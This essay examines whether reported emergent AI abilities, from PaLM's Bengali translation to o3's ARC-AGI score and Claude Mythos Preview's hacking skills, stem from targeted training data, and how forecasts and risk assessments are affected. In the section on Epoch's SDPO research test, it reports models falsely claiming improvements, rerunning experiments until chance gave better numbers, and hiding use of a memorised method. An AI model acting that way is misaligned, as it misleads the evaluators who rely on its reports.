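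Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 models with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they rescored the same answers by counting wrong tokens, the jumps became smooth improvements. When they kept the all-or-nothing scoring but added more questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, one requiring an exact match and the other giving full credit or none on multiple choice. LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the right answer. The researchers also produced jumps in small image models by choosing a suitable metric. They concluded that some reported emergent abilities seem to be products of the analysis, but did not rule out that language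 models can have such abilities.

Jason Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, replied that for many tasks only the exact answer is useful, since someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. He had also seen no substantial evidence that a smooth measure could predict when exact scores would rise. Some jumps remained even when answers could earn partial credit, for example in converting phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) supported this last point by tracking accuracy, the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score on two multiple-choice tests as models trained. All three began to improve only once pretraining loss, the model's error in predicting text, fell below a certain level.

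Researchers still disagree about whether abilities emerge suddenly, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), published in October, presents the question as contested. The metric clearly explains the jumps in arithmetic, among the most prominent examples, but not every jump. A jump in exact scores matters to someone deciding whether to use a model, however it arose, but it is weak evidence that anything changed abruptly inside the model.

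### Why training data is a separate objection

The argument over metrics is about whether an ability improves smoothly or appears suddenly, which doesn't settle what the models learned it from. An ability can improve smoothly without any data aimed at it, or appear suddenly in a series of models that were all trained for the test. Rogers and Luccioni described how training for the test could produce a sudden appearance. If a small and a large model both train on data similar to the test, the large one should do better simply because it has more capacity to learn from that data. The result fits the definition of emergence even though the models learned the ability entirely from that data.

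Wei and colleagues reported signs that training data matters. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, Google's 62-billion-parameter PaLM model did better than chance, while the larger LaMDA and GPT-3 models did not. The researchers suggested that PaLM's training data might be the reason, since it included more multilingual text and code than LaMDA's, though the architecture also differed. Answering questions in Persian seemed to require both PaLM's data and at least 62 billion parameters.

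They also cited chess as an ability that even the largest models still lacked, and asked why it had not emerged. Karvonen later trained a model on nothing but game records, and it played chess with 50 million parameters, less than a thousandth as many as PaLM's 62-billion version, so the larger models' main limitation was evidently not their size.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports an experiment that varied the share of MMLU questions in the training data. The researchers continued training a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters on mixtures of web text and MMLU questions, repeating the run from 80 random starting points. With too few MMLU questions, the models learned nothing useful. When the questions made up 10 per cent of the mixture, the runs split into two groups, one scoring close to zero and the other 25 per cent or above. A model three times larger needed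 a much smaller share of MMLU questions to reach similar ability, so adding test-like data had much the same effect as adding parameters. But random guessing scores 25 per cent on MMLU, and the runs near zero had failed to answer in the right format. Much of the difference between the two groups therefore came from learning how to answer a multiple-choice question.

The mixture of training data also affects how quickly a model benefits from further training. *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy* (2026) compared how well models trained with and without computer code predicted the programs in HumanEval. The exponent relating error to the amount of training data was 0.45 with code and 0.18 without it. In the usual form of such equations, doubling the data would remove about 27 per cent of the error due to limited data with code in the mixture, but only 12 per cent without it. Two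 developers who scale up at the same rate could therefore see an ability appear at very different sizes.

This fits the finding that the apparent threshold on MMLU moved to much smaller models when all the models were given the same fine-tuning. The size at which an ability is reported to emerge therefore depends partly on the mixture of data the models were trained on.

### PaLM and Bengali

In April 2023 the CBS programme *60 Minutes* broadcast a report on Google's AI work. According to BuzzFeed News, correspondent Scott Pelley said that a Google program (PaLM) had "adapted on its own" after someone prompted it in Bengali, a language he claimed it had not been trained to know. James Manyika, a Google vice president, added that with very little prompting it could now translate all of Bengali.

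Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face who had co-led Google's AI ethics team, refuted the broadcast's claim that PaLM had taught itself an unknown language. She replied on Twitter that the model had trained on Bengali. According to Google's own paper on PaLM, Bengali made up 0.026 per cent of the training data. PaLM trained on 780 billion tokens, so that share comes to about 200 million tokens, enough text for hundreds of books.

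Google's own claim was narrower. A spokesman, Jason Post, told BuzzFeed News that the company had never denied training PaLM on Bengali. He said PaLM had learned to complete sentences in many languages, including Bengali and English, but Google had not trained it to translate between them or to answer questions. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had gone further when he demonstrated the model in 2022, saying that "PaLM has never seen parallel sentences between Bengali and English", meaning sentences paired with their translations. Unlike Post's remark, Pichai's was about the contents of the training data, so someone with access to the data could check it.

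Google researchers published such a check in May 2023, a month after the broadcast. Briakou and colleagues ran a language detector over PaLM's training text to find passages in both English and another language, then used a second model to match sentences with similar meanings. About 1.4 per cent of the passages were bilingual, and 0.34 per cent contained at least one translated pair. They found more than 30 million pairs across all 44 languages they examined, including Bengali, with at least thousands of pairs for each. Some pairs had labels such as "French:" before a sentence, the format researchers usually use to ask a language model for a translation.

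Automatic matching makes mistakes, so the researchers tested the pairs it had found. They trained a separate French-to-English translation system on 3.3 million of them. It scored 37.3 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale of 0 to 100. A system trained on the same number of pairs from a standard research collection scored 38.1. The scores were close, so most of the matched pairs were evidently real translations.

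Pichai's statement was therefore almost certainly wrong. In *Oversight of AI*, her testimony to the US Senate, Mitchell (2024) still said only that she was sceptical of it, because developers generally lack a rigorous understanding of their training data. The Google study supports her explanation. Nothing in it suggests that the company added the translations on purpose, so PaLM's ability to translate may well have been unintended, as Post said, even though the model learned it from translations in its training data.

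### What survived without the translations

Finding translations in the data does not prove that the model needed them. Briakou and colleagues therefore trained smaller versions of PaLM, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, and tested the effect of replacing the passages that contained translated pairs with other bilingual text. These passages made up about 0.5 per cent of the data. The table gives average BLEU scores for translating French, German, Spanish and Italian into English.

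| Parameters | Examples in the prompt | All data | Translations removed | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | none | 12.5 | 5.1 | 7.4 |
| 1 billion | five | 14.8 | 8.9 | 5.9 |
| 8 billion | none | 24.0 | 22.2 | 1.8 |
| 8 billion | five | 30.4 | 27.4 | 3.0 |

The best evidence in Google's favour is that removing the translations hurt the larger model much less. Without examples in the prompt, the smaller model lost about 60 per cent of its score and the larger one less than 8 per cent. If this trend continued, the translations would have made little difference to the full PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters. Removing the other bilingual passages as well did not lower the larger model's score further when the prompt had no examples. A version trained only on text that the detector classed as English still scored 17.3.

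The evidence is much weaker for Bengali. The English-only model showed the ability only in languages written in the Latin alphabet, and the detector had probably let some foreign text through. In the group of languages with little training text, which included Bengali, the 8-billion-parameter model scored only 6.6 with all the data and five examples, and 5.0 after the translations were removed. The score fell by about a quarter, but the model could hardly translate these languages to begin with. Nobody ran the ablation on a model the size of the one Pichai demonstrated.

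Later work suggests why some of the ability survived. In *The Reasonableness Behind Unreasonable Translation Capability of Large Language Model*, Fu, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied looser mixtures of English and Chinese in web text. In some documents, only a few words appear beside their translation, such as a newspaper's English name followed by its Chinese name. The researchers further trained an existing 560-million-parameter model on different kinds of bilingual text. Documents with translated words improved its translation about as much as documents with translated sentences, and more for translation into Chinese. Documents with translated words were also far more common than translated sentences in the Chinese web text.

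Briakou and colleagues could not detect translations shorter than a sentence. They counted a passage as bilingual only if it had several consecutive tokens in each language, so isolated translated words could have stayed in the data. The surviving ability may have come from examples that the ablation missed. Still, a model that can learn to translate from scattered words has learned something more general than one that needs millions of sentence pairs. Fu and colleagues found a slight translation signal even in models trained on text from which they had removed all the mixed language they could. They attributed it to digits and symbols common to both languages and to the model's use of the same parameters for both.

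### Denials of targeting

Google's claim was about a skill that turned out to be in its training data. In newer cases, developers deny that they aimed their training at a striking result. Anthropic, for example, says it did not explicitly train its Claude Mythos Preview model for its hacking skills. A prominent case comes from mathematics. Paul Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than n. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that an internal model had disproved this with arrangements of points that have at least n^(1+δ) such pairs for some fixed δ above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

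OpenAI said that the proof came from a general-purpose reasoning model that it had not trained specifically for mathematics, equipped to search through proof strategies, or aimed at the unit distance problem. If that is accurate, neither targeted training nor a purpose-built search program explains the proof. The model also can't have copied a solution, because none existed.

The statement does not rule out extensive mathematical training, and OpenAI did not say how much the general model had. A developer can train a model on a vast number of research papers and worked proofs, then use reinforcement learning on millions of problems with checkable answers. If the training also covers programming, law and everyday conversation, the developer can still truthfully say that it did not train the model specifically for mathematics. A model that does many different things well is general in a useful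 sense, but the label does not describe its training data. Mitchell went too far in telling the Senate that when people call a system general, they are simply not specifying which tasks it trained on.

The denial of targeting also covers only the unit distance problem "in particular", so it does not rule out training on other open problems in geometry or other questions by Erdős. OpenAI tested the model on a collection of Erdős problems but did not say in its announcement how many there were or how many the model solved. One success in ten attempts would suggest a more reliable ability than one in several hundred.

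Outside mathematicians checked the proof, but they had less evidence of how the model reached it. They saw only an edited version of its reasoning, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*. The mathematical tools were known, though their use on this problem appears to be new. Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard University said the literature contained very similar ideas, which the model had not credited. The model may therefore have drawn most of the ideas from its training data, as human mathematicians draw on earlier work, and combined them in a way nobody had tried.

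The proof is correct regardless of how OpenAI trained the model, but the training affects what else we can infer. OpenAI suggested that the abilities behind the proof would also be useful in biology, physics, engineering and medicine. That is more plausible if the model became good at mathematics through broad training than if it did so through intensive practice on problems with checkable answers. Much of the work in biology and medicine can't be checked quickly, and the reinforcement learning experiments with smaller models show that sometimes little of a gain transfers to unfamiliar tasks.

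In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, which was enough for a gold medal. The companies differed in how much they disclosed about targeted training. OpenAI credited general-purpose reinforcement learning and more computing power when answering, and denied using a narrow, task-specific method. Google DeepMind said it had trained its version of Gemini with new reinforcement learning techniques that could use more data on problem-solving and theorem-proving. It said it had also given the model a curated collection of good solutions to mathematics problems and added general hints about Olympiad problems to its instructions.

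OpenAI described its method but said little about its data, so its model may have had just as much mathematical practice as Google's. Google's statement is more useful because readers can see that some of the preparation was aimed at this kind of problem and give the result less weight as evidence of general reasoning. But Google did not say how much data it used or how the model would have scored without that preparation.

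### Questions to ask

Anyone who has to judge a claim that an ability emerged, or that nobody trained for it, can put these questions to the developer:

- Does the claim mean that the ability was sudden, unintended or untaught? Post and Pichai made different claims about the same model, and only Pichai's was about the contents of the data.
- If it was sudden, did the smaller models train on the same data? Does the jump remain with partial credit and a larger number of questions?
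- How much material from the same field did the developer add or favour at each stage, including RL environments? "Not trained specifically for mathematics" does not answer this.
- What kind of data does the developer say was absent, and how did anyone check?
- Has anyone trained a version without the relevant data? If so, how large was it, and what similar material remained?
- How many other problems or skills did the developer try before announcing this one?
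- What broader ability does the developer infer from the result, and has anyone tested the model on tasks that need that ability but look nothing like the training?

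## Correcting forecasts for targeted training

Forecasters often plot the best scores on a test over several years and extend the line, which treats each score as a sample of general progress. If the developer of the newest model trained it on targeted data, forecasters may expect another jump of the same size next year, even though a developer can add such data for the first time only once. They may also assume that other abilities improved as much, when the abilities nobody targeted may hardly have improved.

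### A series with and without disclosure

Suppose the best score on a contract-review test was 20 per cent in 2022 and rose by 6 points a year to 38 per cent in 2025. In 2026 a new model scores 62 per cent, and its developer does not describe its training data. One forecaster concludes that progress has sped up to 24 points a year. A more cautious forecaster fits a straight line through all five scores and gets 9.6 points a year.

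The developer then discloses that the model practised on several thousand contract-review tasks, and that a version trained without them scored 44. As in the spreadsheet example, the practice added the difference, 62 − 44 = 18 points. Without it, the scores are 20, 26, 32, 38 and 44, so progress has not sped up.

| Forecaster's assumption | Score expected in 2027 | First year at 80 or more |
|---|---|---|
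| No disclosure, the latest jump is the new pace | 86 | 2027 |
| No disclosure, straight line through all scores | 64 | 2029 |
| Disclosure, practice goes on adding 18 points | 68 | 2029 |
| Disclosure, ability without the practice | 50 | 2032 |

The cautious forecaster's line happens to give the right date for the test score, but its date for ability without the practice is three years too early. Someone predicting when models will do legal work in general should start from a score of 44, plus whatever part of the 18 points transfers to other tests.

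Straight-line forecasts are crude because no score can exceed 100 and the developer may change the practice. If the developer writes more tasks every year, the score could climb faster. If it trains the next model without them, the score could drop to 50, and a forecaster who did not know why might report that progress had reversed.

Developers sometimes disclose that they used targeted data but not how much it contributed. In this example, the contribution could then be anything from zero to most of the jump, so a reasonable forecast for 2027 would range from 68 to 86. Forecasters faced a similar problem in December 2024, when OpenAI showed a new model called o3.

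### o3 and ARC-AGI

ARC-AGI is a collection of visual puzzles. Each shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. François Chollet designed the test to measure how well a system adapts to unfamiliar tasks. Language models did badly on it for years. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reported in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that GPT-3 scored 0 per cent in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5 per cent in 2024.

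The early version of o3 scored 75.7 per cent on 100 tasks that ARC Prize keeps semi-private, sampling six answers per task at a cost of $26 per task. With about 172 times as much computing power, it sampled 1,024 answers per task at a cost of $4,560 per task and scored 87.5 per cent. At the earlier pace of 1.25 points a year, models would have needed more than half a century to get from 5 to 75.7 per cent. ARC Prize told readers that "all intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated".

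The same post disclosed that OpenAI had trained the model on 75 per cent of the test's public training set, or 300 of 400 tasks. OpenAI had shared no further details. ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training, so it could not say how much of the score came from the ARC data.

An OpenAI employee replied that these tasks were a tiny fraction of o3's training, and that the company had done no extra fine-tuning on them for the final version. Chollet noted that a public training set exists so that developers can adapt their models to the test. OpenAI therefore broke no rule, and memorised answers are an unlikely explanation for success on the semi-private tasks. But a small share of the training can still have a large effect, and OpenAI's statement leaves open how often the model practised on the tasks and at what stage. ARC Prize also reported that a large ensemble of low-compute,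 purpose-built programs could now reach 81 per cent on the private tasks. Few people would call those programs generally intelligent, so a score at this level does not by itself establish general ability.

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, in a different version. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the released model scored 41 per cent at its low reasoning setting and 53 per cent at medium. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor, it stayed below 3 per cent at both settings. OpenAI said that it had not directly trained this version on ARC-AGI, though ARC Prize thought some indirect exposure likely because so many of the tasks are public. (The April post describes the December model's training data as 75 per cent of "the ARC-AGI-1 dataset". The December wording, which specifies the public training set, is narrower and more likely to be exact.)

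The gap of about 23 points between 75.7 and 53 cannot all be credited to the training tasks, because the two versions differed in other ways that could have moved the score. The released o3 was a different model that also processed images, OpenAI had tuned it for chat and products, and it could not use as much computing power per question as the December version. The medium score is also lower because the model returned no answer to seven of the 100 tasks and ARC Prize marked those wrong. At the high setting it answered 37 tasks and got 82 per cent of them right, but those were probably the easier ones, since tasks that finished early had higher accuracy.

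The comparison still puts some limits on what a forecaster could reasonably believe. The released model scored about ten times as high as GPT-4o without direct training on the test, so a forecaster who attributed the December result entirely to the training tasks would have missed a real break in the trend. But using 75.7 per cent as the starting point for the next model would have been 23 to 35 points too high.

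Scores on ARC-AGI-2 then rose quickly. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 45.1 per cent in November 2025, and an updated version reached 84.6 per cent in February 2026. Targeted training, or at least exposure to the test, was still a possible explanation. ARC Prize noticed that a Gemini 3 model used the test's number codes for colours in its reasoning, though the prompt had not mentioned them, and inferred that the training data contained plenty of ARC material. When the foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, replacing grids with interactive games, the leading models scored below 1 per cent. That drop suggests that much of the earlier improvement was tied to the grid format, but the new test may simply be harder, and a launch score is a poor guide to how long a test will remain difficult.

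### The forecasts for MATH

OpenAI disclosed that its targeted data existed, but not what effect it had. Google once disclosed nearly everything, and forecasts were still far off. In the summer of 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best score any model would reach on MATH, a test of competition problems on which the record was then 6.9 per cent. The forecasters, recruited through the prediction platform Hypermind, expected 12.7 per cent by the end of June 2022 and 52 per cent by the middle of 2025.

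Just as the first period ended, Google announced Minerva, which scored 50.3 per cent. Google had taken PaLM, the model from the Bengali case, and trained it further on text from a collection of 38.5 billion tokens of scientific papers and web pages with mathematical notation. It also published PaLM's own score of 8.8 per cent, so readers can work out where most of the improvement came from. After the mathematical training, the model scored 33.6 per cent with one answer per problem, and 50.3 per cent when it answered each problem many times and the most common result was used. The training therefore added about 25 points and the voting about 17. Even the smallest Minerva, with 8 billion parameters, scored 14.1 per cent, higher than the untargeted PaLM, which was almost 70 times larger.

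PaLM scored 8.8 per cent, a little below the forecast of 12.7. The forecasters were roughly right about how well a large general model would do, but wrong about the best score by any method, which is what Steinhardt had asked them to predict.

Google's disclosure explained this miss on the day it happened, too late to prevent it. Forecasters in 2021 could already see that developers could target the test, because MATH came with a large set of practice problems and the record of 6.9 per cent belonged to a small model trained on them. But such training had achieved little so far, and forecasters could not tell how well it would work on a model as large as PaLM. They also needed advance notice from Google to know that someone was about to try. Without such notice, a forecaster can make two estimates, one for the case where a large developer targets the test and one for the case where nobody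 does, and say how likely each case is.

Minerva's jump in mathematics also lasted, and by late 2024 OpenAI's o1 scored above 90 per cent on MATH problems. By then developers routinely trained models on mathematical text and exercises, as they did for GPT-4, Llama 3 and OLMo 2. A forecaster who had subtracted the effect of Minerva's extra training and returned to the old trend would have predicted far too low a score for two years later. The right correction depends on whether other developers will copy the method, as they did for mathematics.

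### A research test whose answer was in the training data

Some forecasts about AI depend on when models will be able to do AI research themselves, so a flawed measurement of that ability could distort many forecasts. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test that illustrates this danger. Epoch AI, a research group, asked models to invent a method for improving a language model after pretraining. It compared their methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which human researchers had recently published and in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. The models in the main test had not seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of processor time for experiments and no internet access.

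GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, and 15 per cent after Epoch adjusted for the model's method making training much slower. Claude Fable 5 found no improvement, though its write-up reported one. Both models repeated near-identical runs until chance produced a better number.

While Epoch was finishing the work, OpenAI and Anthropic released newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score. It built its method on a partial reimplementation of SDPO without disclosing it, and it had searched the starting code for the name "SDPO". Owen and Bye concluded that its score came mostly from memorisation, but on a chart, the step from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra would look like a sharp rise in the ability to invent.

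This can happen without any targeted training. The paper was public, and a developer that collects recent research will pick it up along with thousands of others. A statement about targeted data would not have revealed the problem, because the paper was incidental data. The forecaster needed to find out when each model's training data ended and check for signs that the model had been trained on the paper.

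The newer results still measure whether a model can carry out a known idea, and the models fell short here too. Claude Fable 5.1 abandoned its attempt to implement SDPO after several failed experiments. No model matched the original paper's score, even when it had memorised the method or was given it in full. The test can therefore support a forecast about carrying out research ideas, as long as the two kinds of score aren't joined into one trend line.

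### A break in the loss curve

Pretraining loss, a model's error in predicting text, seems to avoid these difficulties because developers measure it before they teach the model to solve problems or follow instructions. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's loss figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) and proposed loss as a common measure of progress. Pachocki argued that the many techniques aimed at specific abilities are mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data. If he is right, a forecaster could follow the loss and ignore most targeted training.

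METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, analysed the 13 models in the series. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data. In that fit, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. A forecaster who extended the second line would expect very large advances in 2027.

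Changes in training data could explain some of the break. OpenAI measured the loss on a fixed sample of its own code that it had held out of training. Holding the sample out prevents copying, but training on more code, or on code that resembles OpenAI's, would still lower the loss on that sample more than on other text. The scaling experiment with HumanEval found an effect of this kind. OpenAI would not have to intend this result, since a company that builds coding agents has good reason to train on more and better code. To separate such a shift from general progress, a forecaster would need the same models' loss on several other kinds of text and an account of how the training mixture changed.

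Other explanations would also make the second line a poor guide. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, gw (2026) proposed that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and that the delayed improvements then arrived together. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition, which fits this explanation. If so, the company was catching up, and its pace should slow once it has caught up. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) noted that the held-out sample is small and that the figures may not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might be an artefact, although Mowshowitz doubted it.

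Broader measures also give little support to a sevenfold acceleration. The Swedish news site Techkoll, summarising a follow-up note by METR researchers, reports that two indexes combining results from many tests show no break at the same time (*METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026). METR's estimate of the acceleration ranges from fourfold to tenfold, depending on how one fits the lines. The researchers suggested that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens when working on a problem, so test scores can rise while loss stays flat.

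*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that GPT-4o and o3, one of OpenAI's first reasoning models, had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general capability index, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's reply to Pachocki, notes that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Loss therefore misses the effect of practice tasks, though targeted data in pretraining can still affect it.

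### What targeted gains imply for timelines

Some researchers disagree with subtracting the effects of targeted training, as described so far. They argue that if a developer can cheaply raise any score by building practice tasks for it, then the ability to add skills on demand is itself a form of progress, and perhaps the most economically important one.

Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, made this case in a May 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that even if progress in AI algorithms stopped and models had no general intelligence, data on office jobs is valuable enough and easy enough to collect that developers could automate most such work within about five years. On this view, a forecaster should care less about whether a gain transfers than about how much it took to produce. In the invented series, a few thousand practice tasks added 18 points, which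 would itself be a reason to expect developers to train models the same way for accounting, insurance claims and any other work a computer can score. The history of MATH fits this view well.

Experiments on pretraining data also suggest that it is a mistake to discount a gain merely because it came from data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of the public datasets and model designs of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12.0 times as efficient, compared with 3.7 times for better designs. They mention researcher Ryan Greenblatt's argument that many of these data improvements are the kind that automated researchers could find by trial and error. If so, training data could improve faster as models get better.

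That evidence comes from tiny models, and Patel and Han expect careful data selection to matter less for large ones. They also measured efficiency by scores on ten fairly easy tests, most of them multiple choice. Some newer datasets use a classifier that predicts which documents will improve a model's performance, so part of the twelvefold gain may effectively be training on the test task.

Patel had drawn the opposite conclusion about targeted practice in an essay of December 2025. AI companies were paying for large numbers of practice environments that teach models skills such as using a browser or building a spreadsheet. He reasoned that people learn new software at work without a special training course for each program, and that building these skills in beforehand would be pointless if models could do the same. To him, the spending suggested that the companies did not expect their models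 to learn on the job soon. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had made a similar argument on Patel's podcast the month before, saying that models generalise far worse than people do. He compared current models to a student who becomes superb at competitive programming after 10,000 hours of practice, but who should not be expected to do better in a later career than a gifted student who practised for 100.

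Bricken and Patel agree on many of the facts but differ on whether jobs divide into a manageable number of trainable skills. If most of the value lies in a few thousand recurring tasks, developers can train models on each one. If it lies in details that differ between firms and change from week to week, developers can't cover them all, and models will have to transfer what they learn to tasks they weren't trained on. The reinforcement learning experiments give mixed evidence on transfer, which was slight between unlike environments in small models and substantial between kinds of coding work in a very large one.

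The second disagreement is over how much work a computer can score. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR update from November, extended METR's tests to much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, progress on automatically checkable tasks remained exponential. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its researchers judged none of them useful, and the models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Even in programming, automatic scores can overstate what models can do. According to a March 2026 finding in METR's *Notes*, maintainers would have rejected about half of the code changes by recent agents that passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding benchmark.

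A test that developers have not targeted can help separate the two views. Epoch AI looked for acceleration in several measures of progress and found it in all but one, starting around the time reasoning models arrived. The exception was WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks in which a model gets five attempts and no outside tools. A single straight line fitted its results best. Epoch suggested that developers had not focused their reinforcement learning on that kind of setting. This pattern would be expected if the acceleration came largely from targeting, but one test with odd constraints is weak evidence.

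Epoch's own office work gives some evidence that models also improve at tasks their developers did not target. In February 2026, one of its researchers tried to hand his job over to AI, and it failed every task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that by October the leading models earned 65 per cent of the marks on a wider set of the organisation's regular tasks, including graphic design and research planning. Developers are unlikely to have built practice tasks for Epoch's internal work. The two trials used different tasks and different marking, so they do not give a rate of improvement, but the change is hard to explain if models had improved only at what their developers targeted.

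Forecasts based on benchmarks seem to exceed models' performance in use inside AI companies. METR expresses a model's ability as a time horizon, which is how long a person would take to do the tasks that the model completes with a given reliability. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from test scores with those that OpenAI and Google reported from their own work. At 80 per cent reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times longer. Targeted training may be one cause, but real work is also messier, with unclear goals and unwritten context, and the extrapolation is uncertain, so the ratio does not measure the effect of targeting.

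People also disagree about whether a new training method gives a single boost or a lasting change of pace. In November 2026, nostalgebraist (2024) argued in a running thread, *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, that OpenAI's progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company sped up once and then kept to its new pace. On this reading, the likely common cause is large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Anthropic adopted later, so anyone who expected a third acceleration after these two would be counting one change twice. But because the pace stayed higher after each break, subtracting a fixed number of points, as in the invented series, would correct too much. Matheus Popst thinks the higher pace may itself be temporary, because companies are scaling up expensive methods from a very low starting point and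 cannot keep multiplying the spending.

On the evidence so far, targeted gains justify shorter timelines for work that a computer can score and that developers have a commercial reason to train models on. They justify much smaller changes to forecasts of automated research, which needs judgement about what is worth trying. Bricken's argument applies especially to hacking skills, which are easy to score automatically. A forecaster can test it by recording how many months pass before models do well on each new benchmark, and how quickly scores on obscure tests rise over the same period. If models do well on new benchmarks sooner but improve on obscure tests no faster than before, developers are getting better at targeting, whereas if progress on the obscure tests speeds up too, the models are getting better at learning.

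## Correcting risk assessments for targeted training

When a new model is good at hacking, a risk assessor must also judge who else will soon have the same ability and what could prevent that. These judgements depend partly on whether the ability came from general training or from training data chosen to produce it.

### What the origin of a dangerous ability implies

If a model became good at hacking because it became better at programming and reasoning, other developers' models will also become good at hacking as they improve, even if no developer intends it. An assessor can then estimate when each rival's model will match it from how far that model lags in general ability. If the skill came from practice on hacking tasks, the timing depends on who decides to build such tasks. The developer of the third-best model overall could take the lead in hacking within months, and the developer of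 the best model could choose to stay behind.

A criminal group can't afford to pretrain a leading model, but it can download an open-weight model, whose parameters the developer has published, and train it further. If a dangerous ability comes mostly from targeted data, the group needs only that data and a modest amount of computing power. If it comes mostly from general training, the group has to wait until someone publishes a strong enough model.

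Developers also want to know whether leaving some data out would prevent the ability. That should work if the ability depends on narrow material with few other uses. It will achieve little if the model can learn the same thing from ordinary programming data, in which case the developer has to rely on safeguards or restrict who can use the model. An assessor who is wrong about where the ability came from may therefore trust a data filter that does almost nothing, or overlook a small group that has the data needed to train it.

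### Anthropic's account of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public, largely because of its hacking skills. It gave selected organisations access so that they could find and repair flaws in important software, a programme it called Project Glasswing. In an accompanying technical post, Anthropic wrote that it had not explicitly trained the model to have these hacking skills. It said they emerged from broader progress in programming, reasoning and autonomy, which makes a model better at both repairing and exploiting software flaws.

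Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes the training data only in general terms, as a proprietary mix of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. The description does not mention security. The card describes the training after pretraining as "substantial" and intended to produce an assistant that behaves in line with Anthropic's stated values. Readers can't tell whether the model practised on security tasks, or how many.

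The system card also partly explains the model's overall improvement. Anthropic tracks general ability with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. Its models' progress on this index had sped up by a factor of between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where the trend is split into earlier and later periods. After interviewing the people involved, Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research rather than help from AI models. It kept the details secret but gave outside reviewers more information. Anthropic was investigating whether AI had begun to accelerate its own development. Its explanation does not rule out targeted training, because a better way of building practice tasks would also be human research.

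Anthropic's denial concerns its intent, not whether the training data included material on hacking. A developer could train a model to find and repair security flaws as part of ordinary programming work and still say that it had not explicitly trained the model to attack software. Some readers interpreted the denial more broadly. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, said that Anthropic had not trained the model on "security-related tasks". People did much the same with PaLM and Bengali, treating a statement about intent as a statement about data.

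### The contrary hypothesis

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, suspects that targeted training produced most of Mythos Preview's gain in hacking. He hypothesizes that it was probably the first model whose developer seriously used reinforcement learning to train it to carry out and defend against cyberattacks. He calls the idea highly speculative and says he has no inside information.

Millidge mainly argues that hacking suits this kind of training almost perfectly. Reinforcement learning works well where success is much easier to check than to achieve, as with attacks on test software. Open-source programs provide plenty of practice material, and Anthropic already had the infrastructure for training coding agents. More tentatively, he suggests that Anthropic could have turned the hacking tests from its own safety audits into practice tasks.

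He also argues from the pattern of the gains, which were very large in hacking, substantial in programming and smaller in most other areas. In his view, a larger model usually brings broad but modest improvements, while a sharp rise in one ability usually comes from targeted data. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus read the results similarly. *Claude Mythos #3*, another post by Mowshowitz, quotes him as saying the model is "tuned to particular things" and no better at biology than its predecessor. Marcus was wrong about biology, since Anthropic reported continued improvement, including a moderate gain in modelling and designing biological sequences.

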